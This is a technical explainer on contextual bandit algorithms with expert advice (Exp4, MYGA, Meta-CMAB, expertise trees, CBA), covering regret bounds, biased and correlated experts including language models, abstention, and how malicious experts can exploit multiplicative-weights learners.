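Exp4.P had the lowest click rate while learning, just 5% above that of random choice. In deployment it had the highest, with 8% more clicks than Exp4 and 16% more than ε-greedy. The researchers attribute both results to the bonus, which makes Exp4.P explore more and so learn a better policy. If these rates held for buckets of any size, Exp4.P would collect more clicks than ε-greedy overall as long as the learning bucket received less than about 40% of the visitors.

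The experiment doesn't test the guarantee. Regret measures the clicks lost while learning, and Exp4.P came last on that measure. The reported click rates also don't show how much the results would vary between runs, which the bonus is meant to control.

### Regret that shrinks with the best expert's loss

All of these bounds grow with √T, even if the best expert hardly ever fails. Suppose 100 rules choose among 10 treatments for 100,000 patients, and the best rule's choices fail for only 1,000 of them. Exp4's bound on expected regret is 3,035, so its choices could fail for about 4,035 patients on average, four times as many as the best rule's. Agarwal, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017), in *Open Problem*, asked for an algorithm whose regret grows, up to logarithmic factors, as √(L* K ln N), where L* is the best expert's total loss. In this example, that expression is about 215.

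Exp4's proof doesn't give such a bound because its sum of squares includes every arm's full loss, however rarely the learner draws that arm. Tuning the learning rate to rare losses helps only if nearly all the treatments seldom fail. Here the best rule's treatments succeed, but the others may fail half the time.

Never drawing arms whose probability is very low would help, but it can exclude the arm the best rule recommends when that advice matters. The best rule may still have little weight, so when it disagrees with the others, its recommended arm also has a low probability. *Make the Minority Great Again* (Allen-Zhu, Bubeck and Li, 2018) notes that a fixed cutoff gives a regret that grows as (L*)^(2/3).

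Their algorithm, MYGA, uses exponential weights to choose the cutoff. In each round, it sorts the arms by the probability they get from the experts' weighted advice. The *majority arms* are the smallest set of top arms that together have at least half of the probability, and the rest are *minority arms*. A cutoff s removes every minority arm with a probability of s or less and divides its share among the majority arms in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, only the first arm is a majority arm. A cutoff of 0.05 gives 0.64, 0.30, 0.06 and 0, and a cutoff of 0.1 gives 0.70, 0.30, 0 and 0.

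MYGA then adds an auxiliary expert for each cutoff between a small γ and ½, in steps of 1/(2T). Each recommends the algorithm's own mixture with that cutoff applied. The algorithm draws from the mixture with the lowest cutoff, γ. Since the auxiliary experts are part of the mixture they modify, the algorithm must solve an equation for the mixture each round, which takes on the order of KT steps.

The argument is easiest with two arms. MYGA draws the majority arm at least half the time, so that arm's total loss, M, is at most twice the algorithm's own. The minority arm's total loss, m, counted only over the rounds in which the algorithm could have drawn that arm, might be much larger. If it were, a higher cutoff would have avoided much of that loss, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that some cutoff s would have had a total loss at least γ(m − M) below the algorithm's. But each cutoff is one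 of the experts, and exponential weights ensure that the algorithm does nearly as well as every expert. So m can't be much larger than M, and the sum of squares is at most a modest multiple of the algorithm's own loss. If the minority arm is good, the higher cutoffs do badly and lose weight, so the outnumbered expert who recommends that arm keeps its influence.

The resulting regret is of order

√(K ln(NT) L*) + K ln(NT).

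For the medical example this is about 560, before a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The tuning requires an estimate of L*. The bound is also on pseudo-regret, so it doesn't limit the regret of a single run.

Like Exp4, MYGA keeps a weight for every expert, so it can't be used with very large pools. *First- and Second-Order Bounds for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) considers problems in which each arm's loss is a linear function of d features of the context. Applying MYGA there takes on the order of (T/(K²d))^(Kd) experts, which is about 2 × 10¹⁶ with two arms, two features and 100,000 rounds. The paper calls this approach "completely impractical" and instead uses a continuous form of exponential weights, which doesn't list the experts one by one, to obtain a bound that scales with the best policy's loss.

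## When experts are biased

Exp4 does nearly as well as the best expert in its pool, so it inherits that expert's errors. Suppose the site's best rule gets two fewer clicks per hundred visitors than a perfect choice of stories would. Over 100,000 visitors, the rule's errors lose 2,000 clicks, and Exp4 may lose up to 3,035 more while it learns which rule is best. Over ten million visitors, the bound on the loss from learning grows to about 30,350 clicks, but the loss from the rule's errors grows to 200,000.

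Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making*, add this cost to the regret bound. Their experts estimate the reward of every arm instead of naming one. For each expert, they take its largest error on any arm in any round, and ζ is the smallest of these, the one that belongs to the most accurate expert. Compared with the best possible choices, the regret of Exp4-IX is then of order

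√(KT ln N) + ζT.

Per round, the first term becomes negligible as T grows, but the second doesn't. A site that follows this expert can lose up to 2ζ in a round if the expert overrates one arm by ζ and underrates a better one by ζ.

### Errors that all the experts share

Changing the weights can't correct an error that every expert makes. Exp4's probability of choosing an arm is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities for that arm, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If no expert ever gives a science story more than a 5% chance of being shown, the site won't either, whatever weights it learns.

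Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A site that fills its pool with the strongest model from each company may therefore get less variety than expected.

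*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. If Exp4 learned the correct answer after each question, its accuracy would approach 90.5%, so the best model is a better target here than the majority vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with 15 models answering, some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

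### Reversing bad advice

An expert that is usually wrong can still be useful. Suppose a site chooses between two headlines for each visitor, and exactly one of them would get a click. It has four experts, which pick the wrong headline 80%, 55%, 50% and 45% of the time. Over 10,000 visitors, Exp4 approaches the last expert's 4,500 wrong picks. It can't use the first expert's mistakes by choosing the opposite headline, because that would take a negative weight, and Exp4's weights can't go below zero.

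The site can solve this by adding, for each expert, a copy that always recommends the other headline. The copy of the worst expert is wrong only 20% of the time, so Exp4 now approaches 2,000 failures. Doubling the number of experts raises the regret bound only from 235 to 288. Abels and colleagues call this the inversion method.

With two arms, the copy's loss in any round is the sum of the two arms' losses minus the original expert's loss. The copy therefore beats the original exactly when the original does worse than choosing an arm by coin flip. A high failure rate doesn't by itself mean that the copy will do better. If 97% of visitors ignore both headlines, an expert that fails 97% of the time may do exactly as well as a coin flip, in which case its copy also fails 97% of the time.

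Inverting an expert's advice gains little when the advice is close to random. If an expert is wrong 52% of the time, its inverted copy is wrong 48% of the time, which avoids 200 failures in 10,000 compared with a coin flip. That is less than the regret bound, so the site is not guaranteed any gain.

Inversion also gains little when there are many arms. If exactly one of ten stories would get a click, an expert that is always wrong only rules out one story. An inverted copy that chooses at random among the other nine is right 11% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice among all ten. An expert that is wrong 80% of the time is twice as good as random choice, and its inverted copy is right only 9% of the time. Inversion can still work if the expert ranks the arms from worst to best, because the copy can then recommend the arm ranked last.

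The reversed copies slow down learning when the experts are good. With equal starting weights, each expert and its copy cancel out, so the first choice is a coin flip even if all four experts agree. If each expert is right 80% of the time, the site starts with 50% accuracy instead of 80%. The site can avoid most of this loss by giving the copies a combined starting weight of 1%. At the learning rate for eight experts, the regret bound is then 241 against the original experts and 560 against the copies.

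Other corrections work the same way. If the site's operators suspect that all 100 rules score science stories too low, they can add five versions of each rule that raise those scores by different amounts. With 600 experts, the bound for 10 stories and 100,000 visitors rises from 3,035 to 3,577 clicks. The added versions can remove a bias that all the rules share, but only if someone guesses what form the bias takes.

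### Learning to combine the experts

Abels and colleagues propose an alternative, Meta-CMAB, that looks for the best way to combine the experts instead of the best single expert. (CMAB stands for "contextual multi-armed bandit".) It treats the experts' estimates as the context of a new bandit problem. If f_t(a) is the list of the N experts' estimates for arm a in round t, the algorithm assumes that the arm's expected reward is

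θ · f_t(a) = θ_1 f_t^1(a) + … + θ_N f_t^N(a),

with the same weights θ for every arm and every round. The weights don't have to be positive or sum to one, so the algorithm can give a reliably wrong expert a negative weight without needing a copy of it.

Each round has three steps.

1. Estimate the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. If f_s is the list of estimates for the arm chosen in an earlier round s, and r_s is its reward, then V = λI + Σ_s f_s f_sᵀ and θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ_s r_s f_s.
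2. For each arm, calculate the estimated reward θ̂ · f_t(a) and its uncertainty f_t(a)ᵀ V⁻¹ f_t(a).
3. If any arm's uncertainty is above a threshold, choose the most uncertain arm. Otherwise choose the arm with the highest estimated reward.

LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues used for Yahoo! news, adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward. The version with a threshold also explores where the uncertainty is high, but it tolerates some error in the linear assumption.

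The uncertainty is high when the experts disagree in an unusual way. Suppose that two experts both gave the chosen arm an estimate of 1 in each of 100 rounds. With λ = 1, another arm that both rate at 1 has an uncertainty of 0.01. An arm that the first rates at 1 and the second at 0 has an uncertainty of 0.50. The algorithm can't tell from the past rounds which expert to believe, so it tries that arm to find out.

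The formulas need a constant term, added as a feature that always equals 1, to reverse an expert completely. If an expert's estimate is always 1 minus the true reward, the correct formula is 1 minus the estimate. Without the constant, and with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best weight for that expert is +½, so the algorithm would favor the actions the expert rates highest, which are the worst ones.

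A combination can beat the best expert because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose each of N experts has a mean squared error of m, and the errors of any two have a covariance of c. The average of their estimates then has a mean squared error of

(m − c)/N + c.

With m = 0.04 and independent errors, averaging ten experts reduces the error to 0.004. If c is 0.03, averaging ten experts reduces it only to 0.031, and no number of experts can bring it below 0.03, because averaging removes only the errors they don't share.

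### What the bounds say

The table gives the bounds that Abels and colleagues compare, omitting constants and some logarithms. They define ε as the largest error that the best linear combination makes on any arm in any round. The value of ε is never larger than ζ, because following a single expert is also a linear combination.

| Algorithm | Regret from learning | Regret from the experts' errors |
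|---|---|---|
| Experts as arms | √(TN log T) | ζT |
| Exp4-IX | √(KT log N) | ζT |
| Meta-CMAB (UCB) | √(NT log K) | ε√N · T |
| Meta-CMAB (FALCON) | √(KT(N + log T)) | ε√K · T |

The UCB version is the one described above. The FALCON version does not use the uncertainty, and it explores an arm less the further the arm's estimated reward falls below the highest estimate.

Meta-CMAB has to learn N separate weights, so the learning term in its regret grows with √N instead of √(ln N). With 10 arms and 4 experts, this term is slightly smaller for the UCB version than for Exp4-IX (3.0√T against 3.7√T). With 100 experts, it is more than twice as large (15.2√T against 6.8√T).

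The second term is more of a problem, because the UCB bound multiplies ε by √N. With 100 experts, combining them has to cut the largest error to a tenth before this bound beats the one for Exp4-IX in a long run. But averaging N independent experts reduces their typical error by a factor of only about √N, which the √N in the bound cancels. Even in that ideal case, the theory gives no reason to expect the UCB version to beat the best expert over a long run. The FALCON bound does favour combining when the experts are independent and outnumber the arms.

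Meta-CMAB's bounds also assume a fixed relationship between advice and rewards, while Exp4-IX's guarantee against the best expert holds for any losses. If an expert is reliable for half the run and then deliberately misleads the learner, no single set of weights suits both halves.

Exp4 can also use combinations of experts if the site adds them to the pool. With four experts and possible weights of −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, there are 625 combinations, each of which recommends the arm it scores highest. For 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, adding them raises the regret bound from 1,665 to 3,588. With 32 experts, there are more than 10²² combinations. Ridge regression calculates the weights directly, so it doesn't have to list the combinations.

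### Experiments

Abels and colleagues first tested simulated experts, with between 4 and 128 experts and arms and between 10 and 10,000 rounds. In "regression" problems, the arms' average rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In "classification" problems, one arm had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. An error level set how wrong the experts were. In regression problems, experts gave the true rewards at level 0, pure noise at 0.5, and the exact reverse of the true rewards at 1. In classification problems, the level was the probability that an expert gave random advice instead of the correct arm.

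The competitors were Exp4-IX, the simple average of the experts' estimates, and a method that treats experts as arms. Exp4-IX and the experts-as-arms method also had an inverted copy of each expert.

The UCB version had the highest average reward overall and was already ahead in runs of 10 rounds. The Meta-CMAB methods tended to pass the best single expert after about 100 rounds. Exp4-IX scored roughly halfway between random choice and Meta-CMAB. Adding inverted copies of the experts helped Exp4-IX when the experts were worse than random and slowed it down when they were better. In regression problems where every expert was better than random, the simple average was close to optimal, and Meta-CMAB only approached it. When every expert gave pure noise, Meta-CMAB learned nothing.

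To test polarisation, the researchers split the experts into two camps. Each expert gave its camp's shared opinion with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and its own opinion otherwise. Meta-CMAB and the simple average did worse as the camps became more uniform, because fewer independent errors could cancel out. At 0.9, the pool was close to having only two experts. But Exp4-IX improved slightly, since agreement between experts makes learning easier.

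The researchers then used three sets of judgments from crowdsourced workers. Each trial used four randomly chosen workers as experts and included only the questions that all four had answered, so the runs were short. The table also gives Exp4's regret bound for four experts over the same number of rounds.

| Data | Question for the workers | Arms | Rounds | Exp4's bound | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
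| Duchenne | Is this smile real or fake? | 2 | about 250 | 37 | Meta-CMAB |
| Recommendation | How relevant is this web page? | 3 | about 30 | 16 | Meta-CMAB |
| Emotion | How strong is each of six emotions? | 6 | about 20 | 18 | Simple average |

Meta-CMAB beat the best worker on two of the three datasets. The Emotion workers were similar to each other and better than random, and a simple average does well under those conditions.

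These runs were too short for Exp4-IX to learn much. On the Emotion data, a regret bound of 18 in 20 rounds guarantees almost nothing, and the bound for Exp4-IX is even higher. In the simulations, Exp4-IX seemed to catch up with Meta-CMAB on regression problems as the runs got longer.

The results on real judgments have another weakness. The correct answer was often missing from the Duchenne and Recommendation data, so the researchers used a fifth worker's answer instead. If most workers share a mistake, the test counts that mistake as correct.

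Exp4-IX may also have been at a disadvantage because of its implementation. Neu designed it for losses, where the constant γ favours rarely chosen arms. Abels and colleagues' pseudocode applies the same formula to rewards, which shrinks the estimated rewards of rarely chosen arms most and so discourages exploration. With four experts, six arms and 20 rounds, γ is 0.15. The estimated reward then averages 80% of the true reward for an arm with probability 0.6, but only 40% for an arm with probability 0.1. The pseudocode's learning rate is also twice the one Neu recommends. If the experiments followed this pseudocode, they didn't test the algorithm that Neu analysed.

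### Experts who are good at different things

Exp4's regret is measured only against the best single expert over the whole run, even when different experts suit different cases. If 60% of a clinic's patients have heart problems and 40% have skin problems, Exp4 may end up following the cardiologist's advice for all of them.

*Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2023) compares the learner with a benchmark that uses the best expert for each type of case. Any method that follows the same expert for every case has regret against this benchmark that grows in proportion to T. The clinic can avoid this by running a separate copy of Exp4 for each type of patient, but each copy then has fewer patients to learn from. With Z equally common types, the total regret bound grows by a factor of √Z, so an unnecessary split into two equal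 groups raises it by 41%.

Abels and colleagues derive when a split is worthwhile. If a fraction ρ of the rounds falls on one side and the regret without a split is R, the best policies for the two sides must raise the average reward per round by more than

(√ρ + √(1 − ρ) − 1) · R/T.

For the news site with 10 stories and 100 rules, an even split must add at least 1.26 clicks per hundred visitors to be worthwhile over 100,000 visitors, and at least 0.13 over ten million.

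The expertise tree algorithm uses a log to find useful splits of the cases. The log records the advice, the chosen arm, its probability, the reward and some features of each case. For each possible split, the algorithm simulates one learner on each side and estimates their average rewards with importance weighting. It makes the split if it estimates that the two learners together would have done better than a single learner. The learners in the tests were Meta-CMAB, but they could be Exp4.

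The tests used 4 or 32 simulated experts over 1,000 rounds, each giving good advice in some regions and misleading advice in others. A single Meta-CMAB failed to learn when there was more than one region. The trees came closest to the performance of a method that knew the regions in advance, and with only one region they did almost as well as Meta-CMAB. A version of the trees that needs less computation but can't undo a split did worse when there were many irrelevant features, because chance patterns led it to make useless splits.

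### Mixing people and language models

*Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) used expertise trees to combine the judgments of people and language models. The task was to judge whether a news headline was genuine or had its demographic group swapped, for example from men to women. Among the genuine headlines, 17 of the 18 models rated good news about White people as significantly more likely than good news about African Americans.

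The table shows results for groups of eight. Bias is the difference between the average ratings of those two sets of headlines, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Accuracy, simple average | Accuracy, tree | Bias, simple average | Bias, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.611 | 0.749 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Models with the best benchmark scores | 0.654 | 0.752 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Both together | 0.678 | 0.813 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

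The most accurate single model, GPT-4o, scored 0.721, better than every simple average but worse than every tree. Exp4 with these models as experts would approach GPT-4o's score and inherit its bias of 0.24. The models' errors overlapped much more than people's. On a scale from 0 (two judges' errors are unrelated) to 1 (the strongest possible overlap), pairs of models averaged 0.86 and pairs of people 0.39.

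The study trained its trees on headlines with known answers, so every judge was scored on every one. A bandit learner would see the outcome of only one choice per round, so it would need more rounds to find the same weights. The study used a single dataset and models that are now outdated, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence about current models.

### Abstaining when no expert is good

If all the experts are bad, the learner may do better to abstain. A clinic could send a difficult patient to another hospital, for example. If abstaining has a known reward, the learner can add it to Exp4 as an extra arm, along with an expert that always recommends it.

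Suppose rewards range from −1 for harm to 1 for benefit, and abstaining gives 0. With 10 treatments, 100 experts and 100,000 patients, Exp4's regret bound against an expert that always abstains is 6,373, twice the usual figure because the range of rewards is twice as wide. Even if following any of the other experts would harm every patient, Exp4's expected total reward would be at least −6,373, compared with −100,000 from following one of those experts. If the abstaining expert starts with half the weight and the learning rate is set to match, this lower bound rises to −2,470.

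*Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice* (Pasteris, Rumi and colleagues, 2024) makes more use of abstention. An expert can recommend a treatment for the cases it understands and abstain on the rest. The benchmark for Exp4 is one expert, or a weighted average of experts whose weights sum to one. The benchmark for the paper's algorithm, CBA, allows the weights to sum to more than one, as long as the total probability of acting never exceeds one in any round.

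For example, suppose a million patients fall into ten equally common groups, and there are ten possible treatments. Each group has ten specialists, who abstain on everyone else, and one of them earns an average reward of 0.2 per patient in that group. The best single specialist earns 20,000, while the ten good ones together earn 200,000. Exp4's regret bound is about 20,100, so it guarantees almost no reward. CBA guarantees about 94,000.

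Running a separate copy of Exp4 for each group would guarantee more, about 155,000, because the constants in its bound are smaller. CBA is more useful when the site doesn't know which groupings matter. It can start with a very large number of candidate groups, which may overlap, and compete with the best choice of a few that don't overlap. Patients outside those few groups add nothing to the regret bound, because the benchmark abstains on them.

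CBA keeps a weight for each expert and lowers the weights in any round where the total probability of acting would exceed one. If the total is below one, it abstains with the remaining probability. After each round it estimates the reward of each treatment as

1 − (1 − r)/s for the chosen treatment, and 1 for all the others,

where r is the observed reward and s is the probability of choosing that treatment. These estimates are correct on average. When the algorithm abstains, every treatment gets an estimate of 1, the highest possible reward, so the weights of all the experts that recommended acting go up. This prevents it from abstaining forever after a few bad outcomes.

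Pasteris and colleagues tested CBA on four networks, where the task was to guess the category of a randomly chosen node or abstain. CBA beat the earlier algorithms on both artificial networks. On a network of scientific papers, it beat the strongest competitor only when the possible groups came from a community-detection algorithm. The researchers describe the experiments as preliminary and note that CBA does poorly when the groups don't match the structure of the data. The theory also assumes that the advice and the rewards don't depend on what the learner does.

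Both Exp4 and CBA need a limit on how bad a single outcome can be. Exp4 learns about an option by trying it, and its regret bound no longer holds if one trial can do unlimited harm. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a learner that can either follow a fixed policy, which may cause unlimited harm, or abstain for a reward of zero.

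## When an expert is hostile

Exp4's regret bound holds regardless of why experts give the advice they do. Experts may lie, collude or change their behaviour after studying the site's past choices, and the site still does nearly as well as any one expert that stays honest. With 10 stories, 100,000 visitors and 100 experts, the bound is 3,035 clicks whether the other 99 experts are mediocre or all controlled by a rival publisher. Adding more hostile experts raises the bound slowly, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the total number of experts.

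Exp4's guarantee holds only if the losses stay within a known range and the site observes them accurately. A click farm that falsifies the losses breaks the second condition, and different defences apply to that case.

A hostile expert that reacts to the site is an adaptive adversary, which some definitions of regret don't cover. *Faster Rates for Private Adversarial Bandits* (2025), for example, defines the best achievable regret with expert advice against an oblivious adversary only. Exp4's guarantee holds without that restriction, because its proof compares the site's expected loss with that of each expert separately. If neither the honest expert's advice nor the visitors' tastes depend on what the site did earlier, the honest expert's loss is the same as it would be with no hostile expert in the pool. Comparing the site with the honest expert is then as meaningful as it would be against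 an oblivious adversary.

### A betrayal, step by step

A hostile expert can build up a high weight by giving good advice, then switch to bad advice. Suppose two experts choose between two stories for each of 10,000 visitors and always disagree. The honest expert loses 0.3 in every round. The hostile expert loses only 0.1 per round for the first 1,000 rounds, then recommends stories that nobody wants and loses 1 per round.

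After 1,000 rounds, the hostile rule has 200 fewer losses than the honest rule. At the recommended learning rate of 0.0083, that lead gives it 84% of the weight, if the estimated totals match the true ones. By then the site has lost about 138 less than the honest rule. The hostile rule then starts to lose 0.7 more per round than the honest one, so its lead is gone after 200/0.7, or about 286, rounds. Over those rounds the site loses about 138 more than the honest rule, which cancels its earlier gain, and the two rules again have equal weights.

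While the hostile rule's weight falls to 1% over the next 790 rounds or so, the site loses about 84 more than the honest rule. Its total loss is about 3,084, compared with 3,000 for the honest rule and 9,100 for the hostile one. The bound on regret averaged over runs is 167 for this problem. For a single run, the bound is about 921 for Exp4-IX tuned to a 1% probability of failure.

The final gap of 84 is close to (ln 2)/η, and it doesn't depend on how long the hostile rule behaves well, provided that enough rounds remain afterward for the weights to shift. But the later the rule turns hostile, the longer the site's losing streak. If the rule turns after 5,000 rounds, it has a lead of 1,000 and nearly all the weight. It then keeps more than 90% of the weight for about 1,050 rounds, and the site loses on almost every visitor in that time. Regret measures only the total, so it doesn't reflect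 such streaks. A site that can't tolerate them can restart Exp4 every 1,000 rounds, so that no rule can build up a lead for longer than that. This raises the regret bound from 167 to about 527 for the ten runs combined.

Exp4 also never removes the hostile rule. Once the rule's weight is tiny, the site seldom follows it, so its estimated total loss seldom grows, while the honest rule's grows by about 0.3 per round. The hostile rule's share of the weight therefore doubles about every 277 rounds until the site tries it again. If its share is 0.25% when that happens, one failure adds 400 to its estimated total loss and cuts its weight to about 1/28 of its previous value. When no loss exceeds 1, these occasional retries add little to the site's total loss.

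### When one loss can be very large

If losses can be as large as M instead of 1, the regret bound is M times as large. In the betrayal example, allowing a loss of 1,000 raises the bound from 167 to about 166,500, or more than 16 per round. A hostile rule with 84% of the weight could recommend a story with that loss in round 1,001, giving the site an expected loss of 841, four times the lead the rule had built. Exp4 would drop the rule immediately, but only after the site had taken the loss.

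The bound of 166,500 allows for a loss of 1,000 in every round. A site that knows large losses are rare can get a smaller bound, because the proof for the loss form uses the limit of 1 only to bound the sum of the squared losses. If one loss is 1,000 and all the others are at most 1, the squares add up to about 1.02 million. Tuning the learning rate to that sum gives a bound of about 1,189.

In *Improved Algorithms for Adversarial Bandits with Unbounded Losses*, Chen and Zhang (2023) remove the need to know the sizes of the losses in advance, for bandits without expert advice. They note that under the usual bounds a single outlier can add regret on the order of its size times √(KT). Their algorithm for nonnegative losses, UMAB-NN, sets its learning rate from the squares of the losses it has observed. It does not first divide those losses by the arm's probability, because the divided values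 can be large enough to make the rate far too small. Its regret grows, up to logarithmic factors, as the square root of K times the sum of each round's largest squared loss. For the run with one outlier, this expression is about 1,421, whereas 1,000 × √(KT) is about 141,000.

Large gains are harder to handle than large losses. Chen and Zhang note that a big enough gain on a rarely chosen arm can raise that arm's probability of being chosen above one half in a single round. A hostile expert could therefore become trusted after one very large gain. Their second algorithm, UMAB-G, guards against this by counting any gain as at most twice the largest it has counted so far. It also forces some exploration.

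A hostile expert can also choose which cases to get wrong. Suppose that 1 customer in 100 places an order worth 100 and the rest place orders worth 1. A hostile rule fails only on the large orders, and an honest rule fails on 30% of all orders. If the site only counts failures, the hostile rule soon gets most of the weight because it fails on 1% of orders. But it costs the site 1.00 per customer, compared with about 0.60 for the honest rule. The site can prevent this by recording the cost of each failure. Over 10,000 customers, the hostile rule then has a total loss of 10,000 and the honest rule about 5,970. The regret bound tuned to the squared losses is about 1,673, which is less than the difference between the two, so the site is guaranteed to do better than it would by following the hostile rule.

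### Harm that cannot be undone

Regret counts every loss as if gains in other rounds could make up for it, which is true of money but not of irreparable harm. In the betrayal example, the site follows bad advice about 316 times after the hostile rule turns against it, but its regret is only 84 because earlier gains offset much of the loss. If each bad recommendation had a 1% chance of causing irreparable harm, the site would have about a 4% chance of avoiding such harm across all 316, and the 138 losses it saved earlier would not improve that chance.

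*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum of payoffs with their product. Each payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product is the probability of avoiding it in every round. The learner never sees the payoffs and can learn only by asking a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current case. The goal is for total regret, not just regret per round, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

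"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" shows that, in general, a learner that asks its mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. This holds even if an action the mentor took in a similar case is probably safe in the present one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help can go to zero.

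Exp4 has no such mentor. It detects a hostile expert by following that expert's advice, and it keeps retrying experts that have failed. The mentor's policy needn't be perfect, but the learner has to know which source is the mentor, and when the pool contains hostile experts, it doesn't know which ones to trust. The abstaining learner in *Learning When Not to Learn* needs no mentor, because it experiments only on cases close enough to familiar ones to rule out a catastrophe. Its regret bound grows exponentially with the number of features describing a case, so the method suits only problems with few features.

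### Attacks on multiplicative weights

Hedge is one of the *multiplicative weights* algorithms, which multiply an expert's weight by some factor after each mistake. Several studies examine how much damage a malicious expert can do when the learner's algorithm is fixed. They all assume full information, so the learner checks every expert's advice in every round.

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from the advice of two experts. The honest expert is right with probability μ in each round. The malicious one knows the true outcome, the value of μ and the learner's algorithm. The learner predicts the weighted average of the two answers, and its loss is the distance between that prediction and the true outcome, which equals the share of the total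 weight held by experts that were wrong. The learner then multiplies the weight of each wrong expert by a fixed factor ε between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to running Hedge with η = ln(1/ε).

If the malicious expert has to plan all its answers before the first round, always lying is close to optimal. The learner's total loss over T rounds is then (1 − μ)T, which is what the honest expert loses on its own, plus a term of order at most √(T ln T). In Etesami and colleagues' formula with ε = 1/e, the factor they use in simulations, constant lying adds a total of only about 0.96 to the learner's loss, however long the run. They nevertheless conclude that the algorithm is not very robust, since a simple liar does almost as much harm as a clever one.

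A malicious expert does more damage if it can react to past rounds. Its weight relative to the honest expert's depends only on how many more mistakes one has made than the other, so it can take only 2k − 1 values in round k. The best attack can therefore be calculated in a number of steps proportional to T³. In the simulations, this attack always caused the learner a larger loss than the best plan fixed in advance, and the gap grew with the length of the run. The attacker needs to know the outcomes, because an expert that knows nothing about them can do no better, in the worst case, than answer by coin flip.

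In *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) analyse the same learner against an attacker that reacts. They prove that, over long runs, the worst average loss per round is above 1 − μ and at most 1 − μ², and conclude that multiplicative weights "cannot resist" malicious experts.

The lower bound comes from a simple attack. In an example with μ = 0.7 and ε = 1/e, both experts start with half the weight. The malicious expert lies whenever it has half the weight. If the honest expert is right, the malicious expert's weight drops to 27%. It then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which brings its weight back to half, and it lies again. It spends 30% of the rounds at half weight, where the learner loses 0.65 on average, and 70% at the lower weight, where the learner loses 0.22. The learner's overall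 average loss is 0.349 per round, compared with 0.3 for the honest expert, which adds up to about 485 extra losses over 10,000 rounds.

### Why a fixed learning rate is vulnerable

This seems to contradict the theorem that the regret of Hedge per round goes to zero. The theorem, however, depends on choosing a smaller learning rate for longer runs. In a sharper form than the one given earlier, Hedge's bound for two experts is

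(ln 2)/η + ηT/8.

If η stays at 1 as T grows, the second term adds 1/8 per round to the loss bound. With μ = 0.7, the bound therefore allows a loss of up to 0.425 per round. The attack's loss of 0.349 is below this, so the two results are consistent. The bound is also tighter here than the limit of 1 − μ² = 0.51.

Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, identify the weakness that the attack uses. Suppose two experts have equal weights, and one is wrong in the first round and the other in the second. They end level again, with one loss each. The learner loses ½ in the first round, shifts weight to the expert that was right, and then loses more than ½ when that expert fails. Each such loop costs the learner

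½ − 1/(e^η + 1)

more than either expert, which is 0.231 for η = 1 and about η/4 for small η. Bayraktar and colleagues' attacker creates these loops by lying and then telling the truth. With μ = 0.7, it completes 0.21 loops per round on average, and 0.21 × 0.231 is the extra 0.049 per round. The malicious expert is wrong in only 30% of rounds, as often as the honest one, so its record never gives it away.

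With a smaller learning rate, the learner loses less in each loop, but an expert that always lies keeps its influence for longer. For 10,000 rounds with μ = 0.7, the table shows the learner's losses beyond the honest expert's 3,000.

| Learning rate η | Lying and telling the truth in loops | Always lying | Hedge's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 485 | 1 | 1,251 |
| 0.1 | 52 | 7 | 132 |
| 0.0235 (best for the bound) | 12 | 30 | 59 |
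| 0.01 | 5 | 70 | 82 |

An attacker can also run loops for most of the rounds and lie constantly at the end. Gravin and colleagues show that this is the worst kind of attack on a fixed learning rate, and that it causes a regret of √(½ T ln N) in long runs with an even number of experts. This matches the upper bound, which is the 59 in the table. Varying the learning rate over time can reduce the worst-case regret by at most about a third.

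### A falling rate, applied correctly

As a remedy, Bayraktar and colleagues also propose letting the learning rate fall as η_t = √(8 ln 2 / t). Each loop then adds less extra loss than the one before, and the worst average loss returns to 1 − μ. Their proof bounds the extra losses at about 118 over 10,000 rounds.

This protection depends on how the weights are updated. The paper's proof relies on a textbook theorem by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi for a learner that recalculates every weight from the expert's total loss, using the current learning rate. The paper's own update multiplies the previous weight by a factor that uses that round's rate. The two methods give the same weights when the rate is fixed. When the rate falls, the paper's update counts early mistakes much more heavily than late ones, which a malicious expert can exploit.

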